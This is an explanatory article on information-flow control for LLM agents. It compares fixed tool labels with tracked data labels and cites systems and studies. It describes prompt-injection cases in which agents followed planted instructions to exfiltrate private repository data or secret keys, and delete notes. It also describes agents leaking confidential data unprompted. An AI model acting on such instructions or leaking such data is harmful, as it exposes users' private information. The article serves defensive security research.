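# Fixed sensitivity labels and tracked information-flow labels for data handled by LLM agents

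## How an agent leaks data, and what a label is

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) carries out a task by choosing and using software tools. It may search a mailbox, read files, query a company database, edit code or send messages, often doing several of these in one run. It therefore handles data meant for different people, and some of its tools send data to the outside world, so a confidential file opened for one purpose can end up on a public web page.

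One family of defences attaches labels to data, or to the tools that supply it, and ordinary code outside the model uses the labels to decide whether to allow a tool call. Security engineers call this information-flow control. The simpler version uses fixed labels. A developer or administrator labels each tool or data store, for example as "confidential", before the agent runs, and the label stays the same whatever the tool returns. With tracked labels, the system labels pieces of data as they arrive and passes those labels on to whatever the agent derives from them. This lets it distinguish between harmless and sensitive results from the same tool, but it requires a more complex system, and somebody has to know how sensitive each piece of data is.

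### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that turns it into an agent. The application sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model replies with either an answer or a request to call a tool, in a format the application can parse. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation history and sends the history back to the model. This repeats until the model gives its final answer.

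The model receives the history as one string of text, called its context, which holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and every tool result so far. Nothing in the context prevents the model from copying a sentence from the third tool result into the tenth tool call. But the model can only request a call. Every request goes through the application, which decides whether to execute it, so the application is the natural place for a check.

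A leak through this loop needs a source, where data enters the agent; a sink, which is a tool call that sends data out or changes something; and a context that the two share. An agent that reads private files but cannot send anything out cannot leak them through its tools. Neither can an agent that posts publicly from a separate context that private data never entered. Ordinary access control works at the source by keeping the agent away from the data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, explains that a sandbox governs only whether the agent can reach some information. Once the agent has a good reason to reach it, something else must govern where the information goes next.

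Sinks are easy to overlook, and a list that contains only "send email" and "publish" is too short. The position paper analyses an attack on the coding agent Claude Code, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains but ran the network command "ping" without asking. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and put them in the address it pinged, and looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server. Even a web search can be a sink because, as Costa and colleagues note, it may leave traces that outsiders see, for example in a website's visitor statistics.

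### A public issue and a private repository

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs, demonstrates a leak with all the necessary parts. GitHub is a website where developers keep software projects in repositories, some public and some private. Its official server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets an agent read and change these repositories. The researchers set up an account with a public repository, which held a Pac-Man game, and several private ones.

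Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository. The researchers filed one that contained instructions for the agent, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. The user then asked the agent, Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted instructions, followed them to access the private repositories, and opened a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository. The pull request, which anyone could read, named private projects and gave the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

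No tool malfunctioned, and the user had authorised access to both kinds of repository. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Invariant Labs therefore attributes the weakness to the architecture of agent systems and says that GitHub cannot fix it by patching the server. Its page, which also advertises the company's scanning products, reports one demonstration on prepared repositories and gives no success rate. The demonstration shows that data can leak this way, but it provides little evidence of how often an attacker would succeed.

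*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes the case one tool call at a time. The agent lists the issues, lists the repositories, fetches file contents from each and writes what it found into the public repository's README file. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a 2025 blog post on the case, the programmer Simon Willison writes that such an attack becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, is exposed to malicious instructions and has a way to send data out. The private data corresponds to the source and the way out to the sink, and the malicious instructions led the model to move data from one to the other.

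In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a scanner that inspects MCP tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. The scanner is useful but narrow, because private details such as a salary or a plan to move abroad appear in ordinary prose and lack the recognisable form of a token. A label records where the text came from, so it does not depend on what the text looks like.

Agents can also leak data with no attacker involved. Costa and colleagues note that even when all the data is trustworthy, a model may misread what the user wants or make an unnecessary tool call, with consequences similar to those of an attack. An agent that has just read a confidential contract and then drafts a public announcement might include a detail from the contract because it seemed relevant. A detector for planted instructions would miss this leak because there are none to detect. *Agent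 Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component and calls for rules that hold whether the forbidden action comes from outside manipulation, an error by the model or misaligned objectives. A rule about labels can in principle meet this demanding standard because it doesn't depend on why the model requested the call.

### Labels and the join

Computer security researchers faced this problem with ordinary programs half a century ago. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) began a formal model of computer security, which several later reports extended. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) sets out the model's two main rules. A user may read a file only if the user's clearance is at least as high as the file's classification. An untrusted program may not write to a file classified below the program's current level.

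The ban on writing down is the part that matters for agents, as an example from Ravi Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) shows. Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick is loyal, but he uses a text editor that Harry wrote, and the editor secretly copies the file to a place where Harry can read it. Because of such programs, the ban applies to software and not to human users. Someone with secret clearance may still write a public document, but not through a program running at the secret level. An agent that has read a planted instruction is much like Harry's editor, because it uses the user's permissions to carry out someone else's orders.

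In 1976 Dorothy Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, put such rules into a general form. A policy has a set of labels, a relation that lists which label's data may flow to which other label, and an operation that gives the label of combined data. That operation is the join, written ⊔. The simplest case has two confidentiality labels, L for public data and H for confidential data. Information may flow from L to H and within each level, but never from H to L. The join works as follows:

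- L ⊔ L = L
- L ⊔ H = H
- H ⊔ H = H

A paragraph that draws on one public and one private file is therefore confidential.

The join must be at least as restrictive as each of its inputs, and should be no more restrictive than that requires. If data labelled A and data labelled B may each go to some destination, a mixture of the two may go there as well. Labels that obey these conditions form a lattice, the structure in Denning's title. In a lattice, the order in which labels are joined doesn't affect the result, so a system can keep one running label for any amount of material and update it as each new item arrives. An agent's running label is its context label, which is the join of the labels of everything the model has read so far.

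Integrity labels combine in the same way as confidentiality labels, but they record whether data comes from a trusted source (T) or an untrusted one (U), and they limit what the data may influence. T ⊔ U = U, so a single untrusted paragraph makes the whole text untrusted. Sandhu credits the idea to Kenneth Biba and shows that it is the confidentiality model inverted, so the same enforcement code can serve both.

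Costa and colleagues join the two into pairs, from (T, L) for trusted public data to (U, H) for untrusted confidential data. The GitHub demonstration is easy to follow in these terms:

1. The user's request enters the context. By default their system treats user messages as trusted and public, so the context label is (T, L).
2. The agent reads the issue that a stranger filed. The label becomes (U, L).
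3. The agent reads a private repository. The label becomes (U, H).
4. The model requests a public pull request.

In the GitHub case, an integrity rule would refuse the last step because untrusted text could have prompted it. A confidentiality rule would also refuse it, because the context holds private data and the destination is public. If an agent mistakenly leaks data from trusted files, the context label is (T, H), and only the confidentiality rule stops the call.

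Two levels of confidentiality are too coarse for an office in which different people may see different documents. A readers label is more exact: it is the set of people allowed to read the data, and the join is the intersection of the sets. In the example that Costa and colleagues give, A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. Text derived from both gets the label

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

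The agent may send that text only if every recipient belongs to the set. It may send the text to B but not to B and D together, because D may read only one of the two documents and the text might disclose the other. Smaller sets are stricter, and the join never adds readers to a set. If two documents have no reader in common, nobody may receive a text that combines them.

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) modified the Android operating system to track labels inside running apps. Data from the location receiver, the address book and similar sources carried a mark, or taint. The system passed the mark on as apps copied the data, computed with it, stored it or sent it to other apps, and logged any marked data that left the phone. Across 30 popular apps it flagged 105 transmissions, and 15 of the apps sent the user's location to advertisers. The researchers judged 37 of the 105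 transmissions clearly legitimate. Blocking every marked transmission would have stopped those too, so a system that uses tracked labels to do more than raise an alarm needs a good rule about destinations. TaintDroid also missed implicit flows, in which a program reveals something through the choices it makes without copying the data.

TaintDroid could track individual variables because each instruction in a program specifies which values affect which result. A language model has no comparable record because it processes its whole context together, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating the different inputs as an open research problem. Costa and colleagues use a cautious baseline that labels everything the model writes with the join of the labels on everything in its prompt. If the input labels are right, this never misses a copied secret, but it also marks text that does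 not depend on the secret.

Provenance is the record of which sources a piece of data came from, and the vocabulary varies between fields. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of provenance for agents, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that the same retrieved passage counts as evidence in citation research, context in retrieval research and a taint source in security.

### Three separate choices

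The terms "static" and "dynamic" cover three independent design decisions, though descriptions of these systems often treat them as one.

The designer has to choose whether to label tools or data. Bell and LaPadula, whom Rushby quotes, expected their model to bring about "protection of information containers rather than of the information itself". A label on a tool protects a container in this sense, because all of the tool's output counts as equally sensitive. Labels on data can differ from one result to the next. Costa and colleagues also allow a separate label on each field of a result, so an email's subject line and body can have different labels.

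Denning calls a label static if it stays constant and dynamic if it varies with what the object contains. She considered a purely dynamic system impractical because an uncleared user could raise their own clearance by opening a top secret file. The same problem arises with an agent's sinks. A public repository has to stay labelled public even after confidential text has been written to it, because if its label rose to confidential, the policy would allow more confidential text to be written there. Any scheme that tracks data therefore still needs some fixed labels at its boundaries.

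The last decision is whether labels accumulate over the session. If they do, what the agent has already read can affect whether a later call is allowed. If they don't, the system checks each call separately, so reading a private file doesn't affect a public post ten steps later. Sandhu describes the Chinese Wall, a rule from the consulting business that depends on history in this way. A new consultant may open any bank's files, but after opening one bank's files, they may not open another's.

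Existing systems mix the options freely.

| System | What carries the label | Time of labelling | What accumulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaintDroid (Enck and colleagues) | Data | Run time, with one fixed type of mark per source | Marks on variables, messages and files |
| One repository per session (Invariant Labs) | Nothing; the rule lists repository tools | In advance | The repository named in earlier calls |
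| SAMOS (Ntousakis) | Tools | In advance | A confidentiality level for the session |
| Basic planner with tracking (Costa and colleagues) | Data | Run time | The context label |

Invariant Labs proposed a rule to prevent the GitHub attack. It compares the repository named in each tool call with those named earlier and raises a violation if they differ, much like a Chinese Wall around each repository. The rule would have stopped the demonstrated attack without requiring any data to be labelled private. It would also stop an agent from copying a harmless licence text between two public repositories, because it does not take sensitivity into account.

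TaintDroid combines fixed and tracked labels, which suits the phone data it handles. A phone's location receiver returns only location data, so a fixed label for the source is also right for each reading. Many agent tools return more varied data. A tool that opens files, for example, may return a press release on one call and a payroll on the next.

### A repository assistant and three tasks

In an invented example for comparing the schemes, a developer has an assistant with two tools. The tool read_file can read 100 files in the developer's repositories, 90 of them public and 10 private. The tool write_public_file publishes text in a public repository, where anyone can read it. Ntousakis notes a similar difficulty with the real GitHub server, where a tool that fetches files may serve both public and private repositories, and you cannot tell from its name alone which kind a given call will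 touch.

In **Task A**, the owner asks the assistant to correct a public document. The assistant reads the document and publishes the corrected version. No private data enters the context.

In **Task B**, the owner asks a question whose answer is in a private file. The assistant reads the file and answers. In the same session, the owner asks for an unrelated fix to a public file, and the assistant reads that file and publishes the fix. Private data has entered the context, but none of it is in the published text.

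In **Task C**, the owner asks the assistant to look at a public file in which an outsider has planted instructions. The model follows them, reads a private file and publishes what it found.

| Task | Files read | Confidentiality of the context before publication | Origin of the published text | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public | L | Public file | Allow |
| B | Private, then public | H | Public file | Allow |
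| C | Public, then private | H | Private file | Block |

Each of the three tasks consists of calls to read_file followed by a call to write_public_file, so the tool names alone don't distinguish them. Labels on the files distinguish Task A from Task C, but a system that keeps only one confidentiality label for the whole context can't distinguish Task B from Task C, because that label is H in both. Blocking Task B along with Task C is a simple case of label creep, the spread of restrictive labels until they block harmless actions too.

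Integrity labels can distinguish Task B from Task C if only trusted people can edit the public file that the assistant fixes. Task C's context then contains an outsider's text and Task B's does not. If strangers contribute to that file, as is common in open-source projects, both contexts are untrusted and the labels no longer distinguish the tasks. Task B can also leak data by itself if the model, with the private file still in its context, copies a line of it into the public fix. The calls and the file labels are the same as before, but the right decision is now to block.

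## Assigning fixed sensitivity labels to tools

The simplest scheme for the repository assistant is to label its two tools once, before the assistant runs, and forbid certain combinations of them. Someone must list the tools, decide what each can read and where each can write, and create rules against the dangerous sequences.

### From a list of tools to a set of rules

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) works through the procedure for a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. The agent can read event details with list_events, change an event with update_event, and write to any address with send_email. In the paper's example, a user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and, without any attacker involved, mentions the appointment in its email to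 the user's colleagues.

The researchers begin with the people the agent affects, using a method from aviation safety called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. The developer lists these people and what each of them values, restates each value as a possible loss (for privacy, a leak), and looks for behaviour that could cause it. The losses worth preventing become requirements, and the requirements become rules that code can check. For confidentiality, the work comes down to five steps:

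1. List every tool the agent can call, including any built into the application itself, such as a command line.
2. Record the most sensitive data each tool can return, and whether outsiders can write any of it.
3. Record where each tool writes and who can see the result. Send_email is an obvious sink, and update_event is one too if other attendees see the edited event.
4. Work out which sequences could cause a loss, such as list_events followed by send_email.
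5. Choose a response to each sequence and enforce it in code outside the model.

Doshi and colleagues offer four responses to a sequence of tool calls: block it, require it, allow it without asking, or ask the user to confirm. Their most cautious policy blocks send_email once the agent has called list_events, which would have prevented the leak. But the agent has to read the calendar to find a clash, so the policy would also stop it from emailing anyone about a moved meeting, which is a large part of its job.

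They would also require MCP servers to label what each tool can do, how confidential its data is, and whether its output is trustworthy. The protocol currently has only optional hints.

### The four MCP hints

Since March 2025, Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The MCP project's blog explains the hints and the defaults that apply when a server omits them.

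| Hint | Meaning of "true" | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties | True |

By default, a client should treat a tool without hints as one that may delete things and reach the outside world.

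None of the four hints records how confidential a tool's data is. An honest server would give read_file the same hints whether the file is a press release or a payroll. OpenWorldHint comes closest because it helps identify sinks. The blog mentions a possible rule that blocks open-world tools once a session has accessed private data, but something else would have to identify that data. ReadOnlyHint can mislead, since clients may skip confirmation for a read-only tool that is also a sink, such as a web search. GitHub and OpenAI have co-written a draft proposal to add trust and sensitivity annotations to the protocol.

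Many servers leave out the hints. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the declarations of 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official MCP registry and found at least one hint on 74.0% of them. One publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and filled in all four hints on each. Without that publisher, the share with at least one hint falls to 52.8%. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, sampled servers that users install on their own machines and found no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Of the servers with tools, 72 had hints on every tool and 122 had none, so whether a tool has hints seems to depend more on its developer's habits than on its risk.

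Most applications ignore the hints. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the source code of 41 open-source hosts, the applications and software kits that run the model and forward its tool calls. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive had no effect on whether the host asked the user first. The researchers then paired 25 of the hosts with a sample of tools that can delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. In 60.7% of the pairs, nothing forced the host to get human approval. If every host followed the cautious defaults and asked about any tool not marked as safe, that share would drop to 5.4%. But for harmless tools that the researchers' software had flagged as possibly destructive, the share of pairs in which the user faces a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

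### SEAgent's five attributes

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which uses a larger vocabulary, giving each tool five fixed attributes. The first three describe what the tool does, and the other two the data it returns.

| Attribute | Values | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Local, external, physical | Whether the tool acts on the local system, an outside service or a device |
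| Action | Read, write, execute | Whether it retrieves, changes or sets something in motion |
| Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high | The harm the operation could do |
| Privacy | General, personal | Whether the result may hold sensitive personal data |
| Integrity | Trusted, unfiltered | Whether somebody has verified or filtered the result |

While the agent handles a request, SEAgent records which tools, agents and databases have passed information to one another. It compares this record with rules about paths from a source to a sink. One rule against indirect prompt injection denies any path from tool A to tool B if

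- A is external and unfiltered, and
- B writes or executes, with moderate or high sensitivity.

Another rule denies paths to the email tool from any tool that has high sensitivity and returns personal data. This rule covers only the email tool, and SEAgent allows any call that no rule forbids, so the same data could leave through write_public_file unless another rule blocked it.

In the repository assistant, the injection rule would stop Task C if the administrator had labelled read_file external and unfiltered and write_public_file moderate. It would also stop Tasks A and B, because read_file has the same label even when it reads a file that only the owner can edit. Ji and colleagues had a similar problem on a smaller scale in one benchmark, where the only two false alarms involved a Wikipedia tool labelled unfiltered. They note that the label "trusted" would have prevented both. That label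 would also exempt every Wikipedia article from the rule, even though anyone can edit Wikipedia.

### Rules on combinations

Simpler rules need only three yes-or-no labels per tool. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) introduced the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions behind the GitHub attack: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three similar properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. Meta presents the rule as a precaution until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

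A developer can apply such a rule to the list of tools before the agent starts, or to the calls it has made during the session. For the repository assistant, read_file alone has two of the properties, because some files are private and outsiders can write in others, and write_public_file adds the third. Checking the list would prevent the assistant from starting with both tools, while checking the calls would let it read a file and then block every later call to write_public_file.

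The developer of a single tool cannot do this check, so whoever assembles the session has to compare the labels. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so whether a tool such as search_emails is safe depends on the other tools in that session.

Both rules target prompt injection and miss leaks that need no attacker. In the example from Doshi and colleagues, if outsiders cannot write to the calendar, the agent has private data and external communication, only two of Meta's three properties. It satisfies the Rule of Two but still tells colleagues about the medical appointment, a leak that only a confidentiality rule covers.

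### SAMOS and the GitHub attack

SAMOS, the system in Ntousakis's thesis, gives each tool a read confidentiality, for the data it draws on, and a write confidentiality, for the places it writes to. Both are either high or low. A tool that reads private repositories has high read confidentiality, and one that writes to public repositories has low write confidentiality. Up to five optional labels describe capabilities such as network access. A policy can use these, for example, to let data pass from a high-confidentiality tool to a lower one only if the lower one cannot reach the network or the file system.

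A gateway between the agent and its MCP servers stores the labels and keeps a confidentiality level for the session. On the GitHub attack it works as follows:

1. The session opens untainted, at the low level unless the user declares it high.
2. The agent calls list_issues on the public repository. The session is now marked low, and the planted instructions are in the context.
3. The model follows the instructions and requests a file from a private repository, which counts as a high read.
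4. The gateway finds a high read in a session marked as public and refuses it.

With Denning's join, the session would have risen to high at step 3, and the agent would have lost only the ability to publish. SAMOS instead blocks the read, using the session's level as a clearance, much as Bell and LaPadula's model stops users from reading files above their own level. One advantage is that the private text never enters the context, so it cannot leak through an unlisted sink.

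The early refusal also stops a good deal of legitimate work. A developer may want the agent to read a public bug report and then find the bug in private code, or read a public security notice and check whether a private project is affected. Neither job publishes anything, but SAMOS refuses both at the private read. It would also refuse Task B if the owner reversed the order and asked for the public fix before the private question. In that order, the assistant publishes the fix before it needs the private file, so the fix cannot contain anything from that file.

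Ntousakis suggests using a second agent, with its own low session, when a high session needs public information. This keeps the levels separate, but someone must then decide what may pass between the two agents.

The walk-through leaves two points open. The first is whether a public read can lower a high session back to low. Ntousakis writes that each tool call updates the session to the new level, and if a public read could lower it, the agent could then publish private text. Taking the join of the old and new levels would prevent this. The second is the label of list_repositories, which the agent calls between reading the issue and reading the private files in the real attack. If that label is low, the names of private projects, which were part of what leaked in the Invariant Labs demonstration, can still reach the public README file. The thesis contains only this case study and no trial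 on ordinary tasks, so it doesn't measure how much useful work the gateway would refuse.

### The repository assistant with fixed labels

Step 4 also requires the gateway to identify the file as private. It cannot do this with a mixed tool such as read_file, because the administrator has to choose one label for all 100 files. Suppose the rule bars a session from publishing once it has used a high source.

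If read_file is labeled high, the assistant can never publish after reading a file, even one of the 90 public ones. Task A therefore fails, although correcting public documents is the main reason to give the assistant a publishing tool. If read_file is labeled low, all three tasks are allowed and the 10 private files have no protection. Neither label allows all the harmless tasks while blocking the leak.

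| Fixed labels | Task A (harmless) | Task B (harmless) | Task C (leak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_file is high | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| read_file is low | Lets it through | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| Separate tools for public and private files | Lets it through | Stops it | Stops it |

A tool could also be labeled "unsure", and Doshi and colleagues would let such a label trigger a request for the user's confirmation. If the assistant reads one file before each publication, and reads all 100 files equally often, nine out of ten requests would be about a public file. Users who see that many unnecessary requests tend to stop reading them.

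One of the two remedies Ntousakis names is to split the tool into get_public_file, with a low label, and get_private_file, with a high one. The labels stay fixed, and an administrator can still predict what the gateway will do. The model must choose the right tool, and the server must make get_public_file refuse private files, because otherwise a planted instruction could make the model request a private file through the public tool. The server's code must therefore distinguish private files from public ones. GitHub already has that information for repositories, but a company's shared drive may not have it for documents.

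Splitting the tool rescues Task A and still stops Task C. Task B still fails because of label creep.

The other remedy keeps a single tool and changes it to return a label with each result. For example, read_file might return "low" with a press release and "high" with a payroll. This works, but the label is no longer fixed, because it now describes the result and can change with every call. The gateway also receives the label only after the tool has read the file, so it can no longer block the read in advance as in step 4, though it can still withhold the result from the model.

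SEAgent's rules allow a compromise because they can match patterns in a call's arguments. An administrator could list the private repositories and treat read_file as high-sensitivity whenever a call names one of them. The labels would stay fixed but apply to repositories instead of tools. This approach requires an up-to-date list and helps little with a search tool that returns passages from many repositories at once.

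### How reliably people and models label tools

Labelling by hand takes effort and, as Ntousakis concedes, may produce inconsistent labels across deployments. Several groups have therefore tried using a language model instead.

Ji and colleagues gave people and an OpenAI model the descriptions of 80 tools and had them assign the five attributes independently. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The overall kappa was 0.95, but it was 0.77 for sensitivity, the lowest of the five attributes, and 0.87 for privacy. The five values average 0.89, so the overall figure is probably higher because it pools all the attributes, which makes chance agreement rarer. Disagreements about sensitivity can matter because a low rating exempts a tool from SEAgent's injection rule. For example, the people rated a tool that opens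 web addresses as moderately sensitive, while the model rated it low. The researchers recommend that a person review the model's labels.

Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a harder test. Yan gathered 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and had three people label 120 of them, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes tools. The labellers agreed well on data sensitivity (a kappa of 0.89), and a language model matched their consensus for 85.7% of the labelled tools. Yan also built a classifier that enforces permission rules and refined its instructions on 20 of the labelled tools. On the other 100, it matched the human sensitivity labels 77.8% of the time.

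The classifier was also inconsistent on difficult tools. Yan ran it ten times on each of ten such tools, and four received different sensitivity labels between runs. Ten clear tools received the same labels every time. A fixed scheme can store the first label, which removes the inconsistency but may preserve a mistake. In a simulation where the user had forbidden a whole category of action, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses only to 11%, because the classifier was confident in most of its mistakes. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

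These studies measure agreement about tool descriptions, which does not establish that the labels are correct. Yan's annotators saw only each tool's name, description and input format. Annotators could all agree that read_file returns ordinary files and still be wrong about the 10 private ones. The descriptions are also often poor. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of 10,831 MCP servers, found 3,449 that gave parameters the wrong meaning and 3,093 that did not describe what their tools return, which is the data a confidentiality label has to cover.

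Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, show how useful tool descriptions can be for assigning integrity labels. Their system, MCPSec, reads only the published descriptions and looks for tools that could carry an outsider's instructions into the model's context. The researchers examined 177 tools from 20 popular servers and confirmed by experiment that 95 were vulnerable. MCPSec found 94 of the 95, at an average cost of $1.65 per server. It flagged 143 tools in all, so it ruled out only about a fifth of the 177. Some of the 49 flagged tools that were not confirmed as vulnerable may be vulnerable too, since the team could not safely test every tool.

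When the researchers read the source code, they found 35 of the 143 attack scenarios implausible, often because the tool returned only an identifier, a count or a status code. Labelling such a tool "untrusted" would be needlessly strict. But 132 of the 143 flagged tools did nothing to filter outside text, so "untrusted" is a sensible default for a tool that returns such text. Source code would improve the labels. A talk abstract from IBM Research describes a way to infer labels from an agent's code, deployment settings and behaviour while running, but gives no accuracy figures.

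### False labels and labels without enforcement

All of this assumes that tools are described honestly. A malicious server can declare a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files, so under the MCP specification, clients should not rely on hints from untrusted servers. MCPSec also assumes truthful descriptions, and Yan did not test misleading ones.

Honest developers also make false declarations. Yao and colleagues calculate that 5.4% of pairs would still run without approval. These pairs involve destructive tools that their own servers declare read-only or non-destructive. The figure is at least 10.6% when the researchers include destructive tools that their software missed. An organisation can reduce the risk by limiting agents to tools from trusted vendors and letting its own administrator overrule the server's label, as SAMOS does. It also has to recheck the label when an update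 changes the tool.

A correct label is little use if only the model reads it. Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, tested this with a malicious tool that posed as a system status checker. Han's label was stronger than a bare sensitivity level because it instructed the model to inspect the tool's code before calling it, and to treat the tool as high-risk if it could not inspect the code. The label reduced the share of runs in which the model failed to refuse from 90.6% to 9.4%. Han then added a false entry to the agent's stored memory, stating that the user had already approved the tool, and the share rose to 61.7%. One of the three models still followed the label, while the other two followed the false memory.

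Labels in the context can therefore reduce risk, but an attacker who can write to the same context can argue against them. Han calls such labels a soft gate and does not offer them as a replacement for permissions or sandboxing. A confirmation that the model can give by itself has a similar weakness. Yao and colleagues set up a tool that would delete a note only if the call included "confirm=true", then planted an instruction to delete a note. Even when the planted text did not mention the flag, the models supplied it and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts.

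### Advantages of fixed labels

Fixed labels take little work to assign and little time to check. The repository assistant needs only two, compared with 100 if somebody labelled every file, and it needs no more when the owner adds files. SEAgent's policy checks added less than a hundredth of a second on average in two sets of multi-agent tasks.

Fixed labels also allow an audit before deployment. An agent with 20 tools has 400 ordered pairs of tools, and a short program can list every pair that leads from a high source to a low sink. Doshi and colleagues described their calendar agent in Alloy, a language for checking logical models, and the checker searched all sequences of steps up to a set length. Without rules, it quickly found a sequence in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules, it found no such sequence, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify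 the participants. Because the checker tested a model of the agent, the result holds for a real agent only if the labels are right and every call passes through the check. Ji and colleagues also defend fixed attributes as predictable and easy to audit, which matters most in safety-critical work, although they would like later versions to update the attributes at run time.

SAMOS also requires no changes to the agent's planner, prompts or model. To install it, the user edits a configuration file so that the application connects to the gateway instead of the individual MCP servers. But the gateway covers only the calls that pass through it, so a command line built into the application needs separate controls.

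## Labelling data when a tool returns it

For read_file to return a label with each result, something has to supply that label while the agent is running. The records that organisations already keep about who may see what are a safer starting point than a language model's judgement of each text. Yan's classifier was too unreliable on tool descriptions to serve as a security boundary, and file contents are more varied and may include an attacker's text.

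### Permissions, recipients and web addresses

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes built by a team that includes several of Costa's co-authors. One prototype, an optional feature of GitHub's MCP server, labels files and issues from public repositories "public" and "untrusted", and those from private repositories "private" and "trusted".

For email, the sender and recipients can form a readers label. In Microsoft's example, an agent answers Alex's messages. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both messages, its reply has the label

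{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, his name would be in both sets and the reply could go out.

Other records work in a similar way, and each has its own typical mistakes.

| Existing record | Confidentiality label | Integrity label | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| File permissions | The people who can open the file | Trusted if only trusted people can edit it | A payroll shared with everyone by accident counts as public |
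| Email sender and recipients | Everyone on the message | Depends on the sender | A lunch menu sent to one person looks secret |
| Document sensitivity label | The level its author chose, such as "internal" | None | The author forgot to set or update it |
| Web address | Public for the open web, restricted for a site behind a login | Untrusted unless the organisation controls the content | Outsiders can comment on a trusted site |

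Confidentiality depends on who can read the data, and integrity on who can write it. GitHub's feature sets both labels from a repository's visibility, which is simple but rough. Every public file counts as untrusted, even if only its owner can edit it, so the integrity label no longer separates Task B from Task C. A customer's email pasted into a private repository, however, counts as trusted.

Using permissions as labels also gives attackers a reason to change the permissions. If the agent has a tool that can make a repository public or add someone to a shared folder, a planted instruction could lead the agent to loosen the label and then publish the text. Such a tool therefore belongs on the list of sinks.

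### How a wrapper attaches the label

A server's developer can add labels directly, as GitHub did. For other servers, an administrator can put a wrapper between the agent and the tool. For read_file it could work like this:

1. The model requests a file, and the wrapper forwards the request to the real tool.
2. The wrapper receives the text and looks up who can read and edit the file.
3. It turns the answer into a label and joins it with the labels of the call's arguments.
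4. It returns the text together with the label, which it puts in a separate metadata field for the application.

The arguments matter because a tool may copy them into its result. A translation tool holds no data of its own, but its translation of a private paragraph is also private. The separate field matters because an attacker may have written the text. With the label stored in that field, a file cannot change its own label by containing the words "this file is public".

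Microsoft has open-sourced a gateway of this kind. For each tool, someone has to describe the structure of the output, write a short function that computes the labels, and write or choose a policy. This is considerably more work than choosing "high" or "low" once.

A method that takes less work infers labels from the MCP hints and the login requirement. It labels results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. If read_file requires a login, all 100 files become private and Task A fails, as it did when the tool had a fixed high label.

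### One label per result, item or field

Suppose the assistant also has a search tool that returns 10 of the developer's 100 files. If every file is equally likely to be returned, about two-thirds of searches will return at least one of the 10 private files. A single label has to cover the most sensitive part of the result, so all of those results would be labelled private, even though nine-tenths of the developer's files are public.

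If each item has its own label, the application can pass the public files to the model and hold back the private ones. It has to do this before the model reads the result, because once all ten files are in the context, the assistant can't publish any more than it could with a single label for the whole result.

Labels on individual fields are finer still. In the calendar example from Doshi and colleagues, separate labels for an appointment's start time and title would let the application show the model only the start time. The model could then email the user's colleagues without having any information about the medical treatment.

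| Labels on | Result with nine public files and one private file | What the wrapper must know |
|---|---|---|
| The whole result | All ten count as private | The most sensitive file it contains |
| Each item | Nine are usable for publication if the application withholds the tenth | The permissions of every file |
| Each field | The same nine, plus any harmless fields of the tenth | The permissions of every file and the meaning of every field |

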